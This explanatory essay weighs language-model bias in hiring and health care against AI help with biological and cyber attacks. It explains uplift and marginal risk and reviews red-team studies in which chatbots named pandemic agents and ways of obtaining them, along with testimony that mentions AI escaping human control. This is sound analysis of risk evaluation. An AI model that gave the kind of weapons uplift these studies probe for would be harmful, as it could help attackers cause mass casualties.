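# Biological and cyber misuse of language models, and the case for ranking it above bias

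## What is being compared, and what uplift means

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and uses them to answer questions, write prose and code, and operate other software. These models can treat people unfairly and can help people who mean to do harm. Many developers, researchers and governments now rank help with biological and cyber attacks above biased output when deciding which harms to guard against. Fairness researchers have disputed this ranking.

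Suppose an employer uses a language model to rank job applicants, and every working day it places members of one ethnic group slightly too low, across thousands of applications. Suppose too that once in many years the same model gives real help to someone trying to kill a large number of people. Each unfair ranking may deprive one person of a job. The attack may never happen, but it could kill thousands. Testers' hours, research budgets and legislators' time are limited, so somebody has to decide which harm to prioritize.

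### Bias and misuse

Fairness researchers divide the harms of bias into allocative and representational harm. According to *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022), a language model does allocative harm, which the paper calls "allocational", when it distributes resources, opportunities or services inequitably. It does representational harm when it portrays or refers to someone in a negative, stereotypical, denigrating or unfair way because of their identity. A job applicant ranked too low because of bias suffers allocative harm. A model that makes every surgeon in its stories a man and every nurse a woman does representational harm, even if nobody loses a job as a result. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) credits the distinction to a framework that Kate Crawford presented in 2017.

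Allocative harm is easier to count than representational harm. *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) describes allocative harm as immediate and time-bound, whereas representational harm works slowly on beliefs and attitudes and often lies at the root of unfair allocation. Research on bias in language technology nonetheless focused mostly on representational harm. When *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020) sorted papers by the harm their techniques addressed, it listed four under allocative harm and more than forty under stereotyping. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) suggests this is likely because people did not typically use language systems to allocate jobs, loans or housing. That explanation is weaker now that employers can use chatbots to sort job applicants' CVs.

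*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a system's behaviour from its effect in the world. When a system writes a stereotyped sentence, for example, the effect might be that a manager thinks less of a candidate. The same distinction applies to misuse. Most of the argument about biological risk is about the gap between behaviour and effect, because carrying out an attack takes much more than an accurate answer to a dangerous question.

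In misuse, a person intends the harm, and the model can contribute by helping that person or by doing the work itself. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) makes this distinction for laboratory science. A model acting as a laboratory assistant gives instructions and helps troubleshoot failed experiments while a person does the work. An autonomous science agent breaks a task into pieces, runs specialised software and directs laboratory robots with little human input. Testers measure how much better people do with an assistant, but for an agent they measure what it completes and compare that with what an attacker could have achieved using existing tools or hired help. Cyber offence moves more readily from assistance to autonomous action because the work already takes place on computers.

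Biological work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, so written instructions may not be enough. Sandbrink distinguishes three kinds: muscle memory, such as handling a pipette; small adjustments that nobody recorded but somebody could explain; and knowledge scattered among specialists in different fields. He expects AI assistants to help little with muscle memory and more with the other two, though he called the risks in his article "still largely speculative".

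### Uplift, baseline and marginal risk

Uplift is the improvement in people's performance that comes from access to a model, measured against a baseline of what they could do without it. For example, a trial might give 200 novices, people with little or no training in mechanics, an engine each that will not start. Half of them, chosen at random, would get a repair manual, and the other half would get the manual and a language model. If 20 people in the first group and 30 in the second got the engine running, the baseline would be 20 in 100 and the uplift would be ten percentage points. Randomised controlled trials assign people to groups by chance so that the organisers can attribute such a difference to the model.

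The measured uplift depends heavily on the baseline. If the organisers had given the first group nothing at all, perhaps two people would have succeeded, and the organisers could have reported an uplift of 28 points, most of it due to the manual. For a dangerous task, the counterpart of the manual is the internet together with textbooks and ordinary software. A baseline can also be too high to reveal much. If 90 novices succeed with the manual alone, no model can add more than ten. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) had this problem, since volunteers without an AI system mostly managed the work anyway. It proposes defining success based on an explicit account of who the attacker is and what that person has to work with. In the garage, that would mean testing whether a novice can repair the engine with a poor set of tools.

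Organisations define "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI as uplift, while the UK AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, links the term to harmful tasks carried out by bad actors. OpenAI seldom uses the term, and when it does, it means changes between versions of a model, with no human participants involved. Readers who see a claim of "no significant uplift" therefore need to check what the organisation measured and what comparison it used.

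Marginal risk is broader than uplift. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the risk to society that deliberate misuse of open-weight models adds beyond that from closed models or older technology such as web search. Open-weight models are those whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Uplift concerns a person's performance on a task, while marginal risk also takes into account how society defends itself. The paper's procedure is to name a threat and an attacker, then assess the risk and defences that exist without the model, the evidence that the model adds risk, how easily new defences could counter that added risk, and the assumptions the analysis needs.

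In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues applied the procedure to two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because the models had made the images much easier for non-experts to produce, victims had already suffered, and good defences were hard to find. They also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They wrote that this did not make the studies wrong, but that the studies could not by themselves show an increase in risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still make no systematic comparison with existing tools.

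A marginal comparison also has a weakness, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the "boiling frog" scenario. If developers compare each new model only with what is already available, each step may look small while the total risk keeps growing. Fifteen releases that each raise a risk by 5 per cent roughly double it. The report's remedy is to set a tolerable level of risk first and measure each addition against it.

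### From uplift to expected harm

A simple formula connects uplift to the amount of harm one should expect:

expected harm = number of people who try × chance that each succeeds × harm per success

An uplift trial gives evidence only about the middle term, not about the number of people who try, which appears to be very small for mass-casualty attacks. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that biological attacks remain extremely rare even though the United States produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that having the skill does not necessarily translate into wanting to use it. But Transformer also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who worries that models will give skill to malicious people who now lack it. The terms can also rise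 together. Sandbrink notes that more people may attempt a laboratory feat if a model makes it look achievable.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, put numbers to a fuller version of the formula, for a lone attacker or a very small group trying to start an epidemic. He assumed that future systems enabled a further 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to do the laboratory work, that the systems also helped with planning, and that nobody added safeguards. The estimated chance of such an epidemic rose from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent a year. In his model the number of capable people grew about elevenfold but the chance of an epidemic only about sevenfold, partly because he judged the newly capable less likely to try than biologists with doctorates. The ranges are very wide, from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent before the increase and from 0.15 to 13 per cent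 after it. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reached similar medians. Their agreement gives the estimates some support, but they were judging a model that Righetti had built, with hardly any past cases to check it against.

The chance of success needs unpacking as well, because an attack is a chain of steps and the attacker has to get through all of them. If the steps are independent, their chances multiply:

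P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a chain has five steps, four with an even chance of success and one with a 1 in 100 chance, the whole chain succeeds about once in 1,600 attempts. A model that makes one of the easy steps certain doubles the odds to 1 in 800. A model that gives the hard step an even chance of success raises them to 1 in 32. Help with one step therefore matters little while another is very likely to fail, and a tester learns most by finding the hardest step and measuring how much the model helps with it.

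Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, built a model of this kind to examine who is most likely to be behind a biological attack. They gave each would-be attacker a level of "power", with many weak actors and a few very strong ones. An actor's chance of succeeding at each step follows an S-shaped curve as power increases, starting close to zero, rising steeply, then levelling off. When an attack requires many steps, the likely perpetrator is a powerful actor, even though weak ones are far more numerous, because the chances at each step multiply and small ones shrink quickly. Removing a few steps can make a weak actor the more likely perpetrator. When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits every actor's chance of success the most.

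An assistant that helps with a step raises the user's chance of completing it, while an agent that does the step autonomously may remove it from the chain. Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, assumed that the number of steps stayed the same, reasoning that the AI tools of the day could not reliably replace one. This assumption needs rechecking with each generation of tools.

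Small gains from a model can also multiply across steps. If a model makes success at each of five steps a fifth more likely, the whole chain becomes about two and a half times as likely to succeed. Walsh ran this kind of calculation on accuracy scores from an OpenAI exercise. By his account, the model had made no statistically detectable difference to planning, yet the combined chance of success came out more than three times as high with it. That result deserves caution because accidental differences multiply just as real ones do, and a score of five out of ten for a written plan does not mean a 50% chance of carrying it out.

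The Department of Homeland Security used the same arithmetic in its 2006 biological threat assessment, multiplying the probability of each scenario by its consequences. According to the National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, which describes that work, branching diagrams of events and probabilities are insufficient on their own. One difficulty is that an attacker who finds a step blocked can look for another route, which a fixed chain leaves out.

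### What each kind of evidence can show

The easiest evidence to gather comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks on which testers score a model. A high score shows that the model can produce correct answers. No person takes part, so the score cannot show that a novice would ask the right question, notice a wrong answer or manage to act on a right one. This matters less for autonomous action, where testers want to measure the model's own performance. Bias research has a similar gap. According to *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, researchers rarely benchmark the real-world disparities that result from a model's text.

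In a planning trial, participants write a plan or answer questions with or without the model, and experts score what they write. This can show whether the model helps people write better plans than they could with the internet alone, but not whether they could carry those plans out. In a laboratory trial, participants do physical work, so the trial tests tacit knowledge. But they work in a safe setting, on substitutes for the dangerous tasks, and don't have to hide from the police. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risk, told Transformer that the operational side of developing a weapon is less well understood than the laboratory side.

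The engine example can illustrate the statistics used to report trials of either kind. The risk ratio is the success rate with the model divided by the rate without it: 30 per cent over 20 per cent, or 1.5. A confidence interval gives the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. For these two hundred novices the usual 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.9 to 2.5, so the model might have more than doubled success or slightly reduced it. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If the true rates were 20 and 30 per cent, a trial with a hundred people in each group would detect the difference only a little more than one time in three, so a small trial that finds no significant difference may have missed a large effect. Detecting a difference of this size four times in five would take nearly 300 people in each group,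 or about 500 under the stricter significance threshold that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new claims.

A small trial can detect an effect if it is large enough. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a significant benefit from AI agents in a trial where five people tried to reproduce the results of 20 research papers. But five people were too few to show whether the agents helped only in certain fields, and all five had co-authored the study and knew when they had the agent.

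*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) lists choices that affect the result of an uplift study, including whether participants are trained to use AI and whether the model refuses their questions. A trial with the safeguards on measures the model and safeguards together, so it gives little evidence of what the model could do if someone removed them. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about such problems. Models change during a trial, and so does the skill of ordinary users. Members of the comparison group may also secretly use a chatbot at home, which would make the uplift look smaller than it is.

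Real incidents prove that harm can happen outside a trial, but they have no comparison group, so investigators have to infer what the attacker would have achieved without the model. Unfair rankings are easier to study because they leave thousands of decisions that an auditor can count. For the rarest attacks, even a long record is weak evidence of whether the risk has changed. If Righetti's estimates were right and the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, the chance of a decade without one would fall only from about 98 to 90 per cent.

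## Up to early 2023: bias heads the list of harms

Two papers from 2021 set out the harms that researchers then expected from language models. Both gave much more space to biased and abusive text than to deliberate misuse. Only one mentioned weapons in its discussion of misuse, and only in connection with computer code.

### What the early lists put first

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, asked whether language models could be too big. A "stochastic parrot" is their name for a program that strings words together according to probability, without reference to meaning. They put environmental harm first. By one estimate they cite, training a single language-processing model, including an automated search for its best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. They also objected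 to who would bear this harm. People in the Maldives, for example, face rising seas, but nobody was building models of similar size in their language.

Bias in the training data came next. Internet text overrepresents younger people and richer countries, and Bender and colleagues argued that racist and misogynistic views are more common in it than in the population. A model trained on this text would repeat those views, people would publish its output, and the next model would learn from it. Some of the harms in the paper had already happened. Israeli police, for example, had arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

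The paper discussed deliberate misuse only after bias and abusive language. Its examples were automatically written term papers, social media bots and text that makes an extremist recruitment board look busier than it is. It also mentioned that people might ask a model for "dangerous knowledge", but its example was advice on avoiding tax.

Timnit Gebru, one of the paper's authors, co-directed Google's ethics team. According to *Stochastic Parrots*, an article about the paper in the magazine Science for the People, Google fired her after she refused to take her name off the paper, nine days before the conference accepted it.

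*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), a paper from DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, lists 21 risks in six areas. The first area is discrimination, exclusion and toxic language, followed by leaks of private or sensitive information, false information, and malicious uses. One of the four malicious uses is help with writing code for cyber attacks or weapons. The weapons meant are autonomous weapon systems, so this entry does not cover disease or laboratory work.

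Weidinger and colleagues also marked each risk as "observed" or "anticipated". They marked stereotyping as observed, citing tests in which OpenAI's GPT-3 completed analogies by pairing "Muslim" with "terrorist" 23 per cent of the time. They expected such results by default, because developers train a model to match its training text as closely as possible, including its prejudices. They marked all four malicious uses as anticipated. Code written by language models still needed a person to correct it, and the researchers thought that models might write simple malicious programs once it no longer did.

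The DeepMind list groups risks by how they arise and doesn't rank them by severity. It also leaves out risks that depended on abilities DeepMind thought were several years away. DeepMind finished the work in the summer of 2021, when no model could have been much help to an attacker. A model needs no special ability to repeat a stereotype, so a list limited to abilities that models had or would soon have was likely to give bias a prominent place. The early lists are therefore good evidence that bias was already a problem, but they don't help much in predicting how serious misuse would become as models improved.

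### Cost as a stand-in for need

One of the most carefully measured cases of allocative harm involves software that was not a language model. American health systems give extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to some patients with complex illnesses. This help is expensive, so the health systems use software to decide who gets it.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used program of this kind in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. They had the program's scores, the data it used and the patients' medical records, so they could compare each score with how ill the patient turned out to be.

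The program was supposed to find the patients who most needed care, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Sick people generally use more care, though someone who struggles to get to a doctor may cost little however ill they are, and Black patients had less access to care. On average they had 58 per cent more active chronic illnesses than White patients, yet their care cost only 12 per cent more. They made fewer outpatient visits and nearly twice as many emergency visits. A program could therefore predict cost well and still underestimate how ill Black patients were.

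The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if their scores were in the top 3 per cent. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The number of people who lost out nationally is harder to estimate. Obermeyer and colleagues write that the software affected millions of patients. They also cite an industry estimate of 200 million people a year, but that covers all risk-prediction tools of this kind, and they examined only one. They counted places on a programme, so their figures don't show how much sicker anyone became without one. Still, health systems widely regarded the programmes as effective, so a missed place was probably a real loss.

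### Audits of language models in hiring

A hiring program can go wrong in a similar way if it treats past hiring decisions as a measure of merit. Weidinger and colleagues report that Amazon trained a program to rank CVs and found that it marked down those containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Engineers corrected this, but the program still disadvantaged women because the company's hiring history was biased. Amazon eventually abandoned the project.

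Researchers have measured bias in language models with a method that economists use on employers. The economists send out pairs of made-up job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, then count the callbacks. In a large experiment at 108 big American firms, applicants with typically White names received callbacks 1.6 percentage points more often than those with typically Black names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) repeated the exercise with language models in place of the employers.

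Researchers took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and created four pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White one. Each of 14 models assessed 24,024 pairs, one applicant at a time, and answered yes or no to offering a phone interview.

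The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in about 94 per cent of pairs. It accepted only the applicant with the White name in 953 pairs, and only the one with the Black name in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is 2.12 per cent of the total, slightly larger than the gap in the experiment with human recruiters.

Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, and the other four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results were not significant after correction for the number of models tested. The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that training meant to improve models' behaviour caused the reversal, but they didn't test this, and only one model in the study dates from 2023. They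 consider a gap in either direction unfair.

The human experiment also provides a baseline for considering the marginal risk of bias. An employer that replaced its recruiters with GPT-3.5-turbo might have widened the racial gap by about half a point. With one of the later models, it might have closed or reversed the gap. The comparison is rough because real recruiters and the models worked from different materials and under different conditions.

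A second audit suggests the older kind of bias has not disappeared. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six open-weight models and varied the wording of the job advertisement. "Agentic" language, which stresses qualities such as independence and assertiveness, lowered female candidates' scores, and "communal" language, which stresses cooperation, partly reversed the drop. Language hinting that some groups were unwelcome had a larger effect on non-White candidates. On a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means every comparison goes the same way, the effect was 0.309 for women and between 0.646 and 0.758 for non-White candidates. When the models played job seekers instead of recruiters, such hints also made the non-White characters less likely to express interest.

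The two audits are compatible. Gao and colleagues gave the models only the firm, job title, place and date of each advertisement, so they could not have detected bias that depends on the rest of the wording. The second audit told the models which group each candidate belonged to and found that this label was the main cause of the differences. CVs seldom state a person's race, so the effect may be smaller in practice.

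Better predictions do not guarantee fairer decisions either. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 study of lending in which machine learning models predicted more accurately than older methods but widened disparities between racial groups.

### How small differences add up

A gap of two percentage points makes little difference to a single application. But if a model with GPT-3.5-turbo's gap screened a million applications from people with Black names, about 21,000 fewer would lead to a phone interview than if the same applications had carried White names.

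The number of employers using the same model also matters. Suppose an applicant has a 30 per cent chance of an interview at each of ten firms. If the firms decide independently, the chance that all ten reject her is about 3 per cent. If they all use one model and it gives her the same answer every time, the chance is 70 per cent. Real firms have different jobs to fill and give their software different instructions, so the true figure would usually lie in between. But an applicant who gets an unfair answer from a shared model has fewer chances of a fair one elsewhere.

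Some suppliers already have this kind of reach. According to Gao and colleagues, virtually all Fortune 500 companies use screening software from a firm called Workday. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims that its software discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers, but did not decide whether the claims were true. An advantage of a shared supplier is that a single correction can reach every employer at once.

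It is hard for the people affected to ask for a correction. Bender and colleagues described bias in automated classification as "largely invisible" to both the people who use a system and the people it makes decisions about. A rejected applicant can't see what the model would have answered if her name were different. Even GPT-3.5-turbo accepted the White-named applicant and rejected the otherwise identical Black-named one in only about 4 pairs out of 100, so nobody could have inferred the bias from a few rejections.

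Representational harm can be just as hard to spot. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of a model that writes fantasy stories in which the villain is always a man. A reader would need to see many of these stories to notice the pattern.

### From a biased score to a lost job

Neither hiring audit measured how many people lost a job, and the applicants in both were fictional. A phone interview is an early stage of hiring, and a recruiter may overrule the model. If the model scores candidates, a small penalty changes the outcome only for those close to the cut-off. If one interview in ten led to a job, a gap of 2.12 percentage points would mean about two fewer jobs for Black applicants per 1,000 applications. This assumes that interviewers neither correct the model's bias nor add their own.

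The total loss is also hard to define. When an employer unfairly rejects one applicant, somebody else usually gets the job, so part of the harm is a transfer. The transfer is still unjust, and it does more damage if the same people keep losing. To measure this, researchers would need to follow real applicants across many employers for years.

They would also need access that companies rarely give. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the bias to its cause because they had the program's inputs and scores and the patients' later records. Most commercial programs are proprietary, so outsiders usually have to submit test cases and infer how the program works from the results.

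### Early signs of the other worry

In *Large Language Models and Biorisk*, D'Alessandro, Lloyd and Sharadin describe an experiment that Urbina and colleagues at a small drug-discovery company published in 2022 on the misuse of their own software. The software proposes new molecules that might make good medicines, and it normally avoids any it predicts will be harmful. The researchers made it look for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 candidates, many of them new and with higher predicted toxicity than known agents.

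The experiment used no language model and concerned chemical agents, not biological ones. Experts ran specialist software, and the results were computer predictions about molecules. The experiment showed that people could easily redirect a tool built for medicine towards harmful designs, but it did not test whether a novice could make anything from those designs.

By March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, the company was testing whether its models could help with weapons and cyber attacks. The *GPT-4 System Card*, its report on the model, lists 12 areas of risk. Bias and unequal quality of service come third, weapons (including biological ones) fifth and cybersecurity seventh, though a footnote says the order is not meant as a hierarchy. OpenAI had brought in more than 50 outside experts, from fields including fairness, biological risk and cybersecurity, to help it look for problems.

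The testers found that GPT-4 reinforced stereotypes and that some versions gave evasive answers when asked whether women should be allowed to vote. The tests focused on representational harm, so they provided little evidence about allocative harm. OpenAI wrote that anyone using the model to help allocate jobs or other opportunities should carefully check how it performed for different groups. It banned the model's use in high-risk government decisions, such as those in criminal justice and asylum cases.

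To assess the weapons risk, testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI thought that the information would be most useful to people without scientific training. But many answers were vague, impractical or wrong, and longer answers were more likely to contain errors. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 was not enough by itself to produce a weapon, partly because an attacker would also need materials and laboratory equipment. Experts made the comparison, so the result may not hold for novices.

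The marginal risk looked smaller in cybersecurity. GPT-4 could explain some software flaws and draft deceptive emails, but it was poor at turning the flaws into working attacks. Existing tools were better at finding new flaws.

OpenAI trained the released version of GPT-4 to refuse many dangerous requests. Refusal works less well against bias, because a model can give biased answers to ordinary requests, such as an employer's request to rank CVs. OpenAI noted that refusals can also make bias worse, for example if a model refuses to demean one group but agrees to demean another.

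## 2023: the argument for putting mass-casualty misuse first, and the replies

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked United States senators to treat AI help with biological attacks as a more urgent problem than bias. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), he sorted the risks of AI by when he expected them to arrive. He put bias, privacy and misinformation among the short-term risks, which models already posed or soon would. He classed misuse of biology as a medium-term risk, two to three years away. The long-term risks came from AI systems that might act independently and escape human control.

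Amodei called the short-term risks "certainly important" and described Anthropic's efforts to reduce bias. He also wanted every powerful new model to pass safety tests before release. He said the tests should give "top priority" to threats to national security, such as the misuse of biology or computer systems, because these were both imminent and severe, but "could also cover" bias, misinformation, privacy, child safety and copyright.

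He based part of his forecast on the general speed of progress. By his figures, developers were using two to five times as many chips each year to train a model, the chips doubled in speed every one to two years, and training methods became about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these rates come to roughly six- to twentyfold growth a year. No one can work out from that rate alone when a model will solve a particular laboratory problem, so he based the date mainly on a six-month study Anthropic had carried out with biosecurity experts.

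According to Amodei, some steps in misusing biology require knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. The study found that models could supply part of it, though "incompletely and unreliably". He saw a substantial risk that the models of 2025 or 2026 would fill in "all the missing pieces" unless developers added safeguards. He gave only a coarse summary of the study in public and offered senators a private briefing on the rest, so outside researchers had little to examine.

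The hearing covered much more than biology. In the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell each mentioned discrimination or bias as a known risk, then spent more time on the loss of human control. The chairman's first question was about threats to elections.

### The evidence on offer

Anthropic had asked Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, to "red-team" its models, which means probing them for dangerous behaviour as an adversary would. Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD*, described this work to a Senate forum in December. His team wrote several dozen questions about gaps in knowledge along the whole route to a biological weapon. They asked each question at least ten times because a model's answers can vary. The models answered almost every question accurately at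 least some of the time, and a few critical ones nearly always. One tester, who had done postdoctoral research on a virus capable of causing a pandemic, found that the models could help with common laboratory problems at a postdoctoral level.

A model that is right only some of the time may not be much use to a novice. Suppose it answers a question correctly three times in ten. In ten attempts it has a 97 per cent chance of giving at least one correct answer, but the novice may not be able to tell which answers are correct. If a plan needs correct answers to five such questions and the novice accepts the first answer to each, all five will be right only about once in 400 attempts. If the model is right nine times in ten, all five will be right 59 per cent of the time. A fall in the error rate therefore matters much more for a long task than for a single question.

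Gryphon found the error rate was falling. It tested versions that simulated the models of several months or a year earlier, asking more than a dozen questions 10,000 times, and the earlier versions did significantly worse. Casagrande thought that the same study a year earlier would probably have found a low risk, and that a year later there might already be models that could truly help an attacker. Gryphon's test is better evidence of a trend than Amodei's figures on chips, because it measures answers about biology directly. But Casagrande wrote that nobody had made a large enough comparison between models and ordinary sources of information. Gryphon had helped RAND with a first trial, which he called preliminary because few teams took part.

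A classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had the same gap and much looser methods. Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, report that three groups of three or four people without scientific training spent an hour asking GPT-4 and other chatbots how somebody might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named possible agents and outlined ways of obtaining them. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

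The exercise can't support such a broad conclusion. No control group used a search engine alone, and the participants could use search engines alongside the chatbots. They had already heard experts discuss biological risk, and they ran out of time before asking for step-by-step help with laboratory work. Soice and colleagues acknowledged that the exercise was qualitative and lacked detailed records. They also acknowledged that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert in reliably causing a pandemic, which they attributed more to the lack of public knowledge about suitable agents than to the limits of the chatbots. The exercise is better evidence that safeguards were weak in 2023, because the chatbots gave most of their answers freely.

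Alexander Titus, who had led biotechnology strategy at the Department of Defense, addressed the same Senate forum as Casagrande. Titus (2023), in *Written statement of Alexander J. Titus, PhD*, wrote that whenever he met people red-teaming models for biological risk, he asked how much of the information was already on the internet. As far as he knew, none of them had made the comparison. He accepted that the models could pull together information useful to an attacker, but without a baseline, nobody could tell how much risk they added.

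Sandbrink also noted that the classroom exercise had no control group. His main point was that people should distinguish language models from biological design tools, which are programs trained on biological data that help scientists design proteins and may eventually help them design whole organisms. Language models give more people access to abilities that specialists already have, while design tools could let skilled people do things nobody can do now, including making agents worse than any in nature. In the formula for expected harm, a language model mainly raises the chance that an attempt succeeds, while a design tool raises the harm from each success. These effects multiply, so if one doubled the number of successful attacks and the other tripled the deaths from each, expected deaths would rise sixfold.

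Sandbrink thought terrorists were unlikely to use such designed agents, because very few people have the motive and the work would take considerable skill, time and resources. He expected better language models to lower the skill barrier. The distinction also matters for safeguards, since a chatbot's refusals don't control a design tool, and developers often released those tools for anyone to download.

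### Why biology came before bias

The argument for Amodei's ranking starts with severity. Soice and colleagues put the deaths from COVID-19 at 20 million or more, considerably more than a large nuclear weapon would kill in a major city. Bias can cost lives too, for example if software keeps seriously ill patients out of a care programme, but it is hard to see how one biased model could kill on that scale.

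Biology and cyber offence also differ in severity. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, published by the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, treats biological weapons as the most worrying category of new weapon. It argues that even the most damaging cyber attacks would not come close to causing human extinction by themselves, though they could give attackers access to more dangerous weapons. Amodei put biology and cyber attacks in the same priority group, but severity is a much stronger argument for prioritising biology than for prioritising cyber attacks.

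Contagion makes a biological attack harder to contain. Anthropic says a virus differs in kind from weapons with more local effects because it can spread beyond its first target. If infections doubled every four days, ten would become more than 10,000 in 40 days. An attacker would need to succeed only once, on a small scale, and the authorities might have only a few weeks to respond. By contrast, the harm from a biased hiring model grows roughly in line with the number of applications it handles, so an employer can stop further harm by switching it off.

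Death is also irreversible, and so in practice is the release of an open-weight model, because the developer can't recall the copies. But bias can cause irreversible losses too. A man who goes to prison because of a faulty face match can't get those years back. The difference is how many people could suffer such a loss before anyone had time to intervene.

Another premise is that some people want to cause mass death and lack only the skill. Amodei argued that the need for specialised expertise keeps the public safe, and that models could greatly widen the range of people able to attack. Anthropic adds that cheaper materials and easier access to standard equipment may already have lowered other barriers. Nobody knows how many people have the motive without the skill, or how many of them would give up at some other step.

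The argument's final premise is that developers can find and correct bias after release but would discover a mistake about a pandemic too late. Amodei came close to saying this when he told the senators that it was hard to find all of a model's bad behaviour before releasing it widely, "which is what creates the risk". The hiring cases only partly support this premise. Later models did not share GPT-3.5-turbo's preference for White names, but most showed the opposite tendency, and Amazon abandoned its CV-ranking program. Correcting a model also does not help the applicants it has already rejected.

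Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026 in an essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. By then he was worried about systems more capable than a chatbot that fills in missing knowledge. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he believed that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist within a year or two, meaning machines with the ability of Nobel laureates in many fields that could build things on their own. Biology was still his greatest worry about misuse, partly because biological attacks are so hard to defend against. Even so, he wrote in the essay that people could overcome the risks if they acted decisively and carefully, and that the odds were good. TheZvi's critical review, *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements.

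### A comparison with invented figures

Suppose that 1,000 people attempt a biological attack, that each success kills a million people, and that a language model makes each attempt one and a half times as likely to succeed. These figures and the two starting chances of success in the table are invented.

| | Chance of 1 in 1,000 per attempt | Chance of 1 in a million per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths without the model | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
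| Expected deaths with the model | 1,500,000 | 1,500 |
| Deaths added by the model | 500,000 | 500 |
| Chance of at least one success, without the model | 63% | 0.10% |
| Chance of at least one success, with the model | 78% | 0.15% |

The risk ratio is 1.5 in both columns, but the model adds a thousand times as many expected deaths in one as in the other. Even a trial that measured the ratio perfectly would not show which column is closer to the truth.

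The choice of column can change the ranking. At the rate in the hiring audit, Black applicants would lose about 21,000 interviews per million applications if employers used a model with GPT-3.5-turbo's bias. Most people would probably rank 500,000 expected deaths above that. The decision is harder if the expected number is 500 and there is a 99.85 per cent chance that nobody dies, especially if employers use the biased model for hundreds of millions of applications. Priorities also depend on how much of each harm a given amount of work would prevent. A team of testers that could remove half the bias but only a hundredth of the added biological risk might do more good by working on bias, even if the biological risk were larger.

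The historical record can't show which column is right. Even 1,000 failed attempts would favour the lower chance by less than three to one, and the real number of serious attempts appears to be far smaller. Amodei's ranking depends on a baseline that nobody has measured. Righetti's estimates rely on expert judgement instead, and their ranges are very wide.

### Certain harms and possible catastrophes

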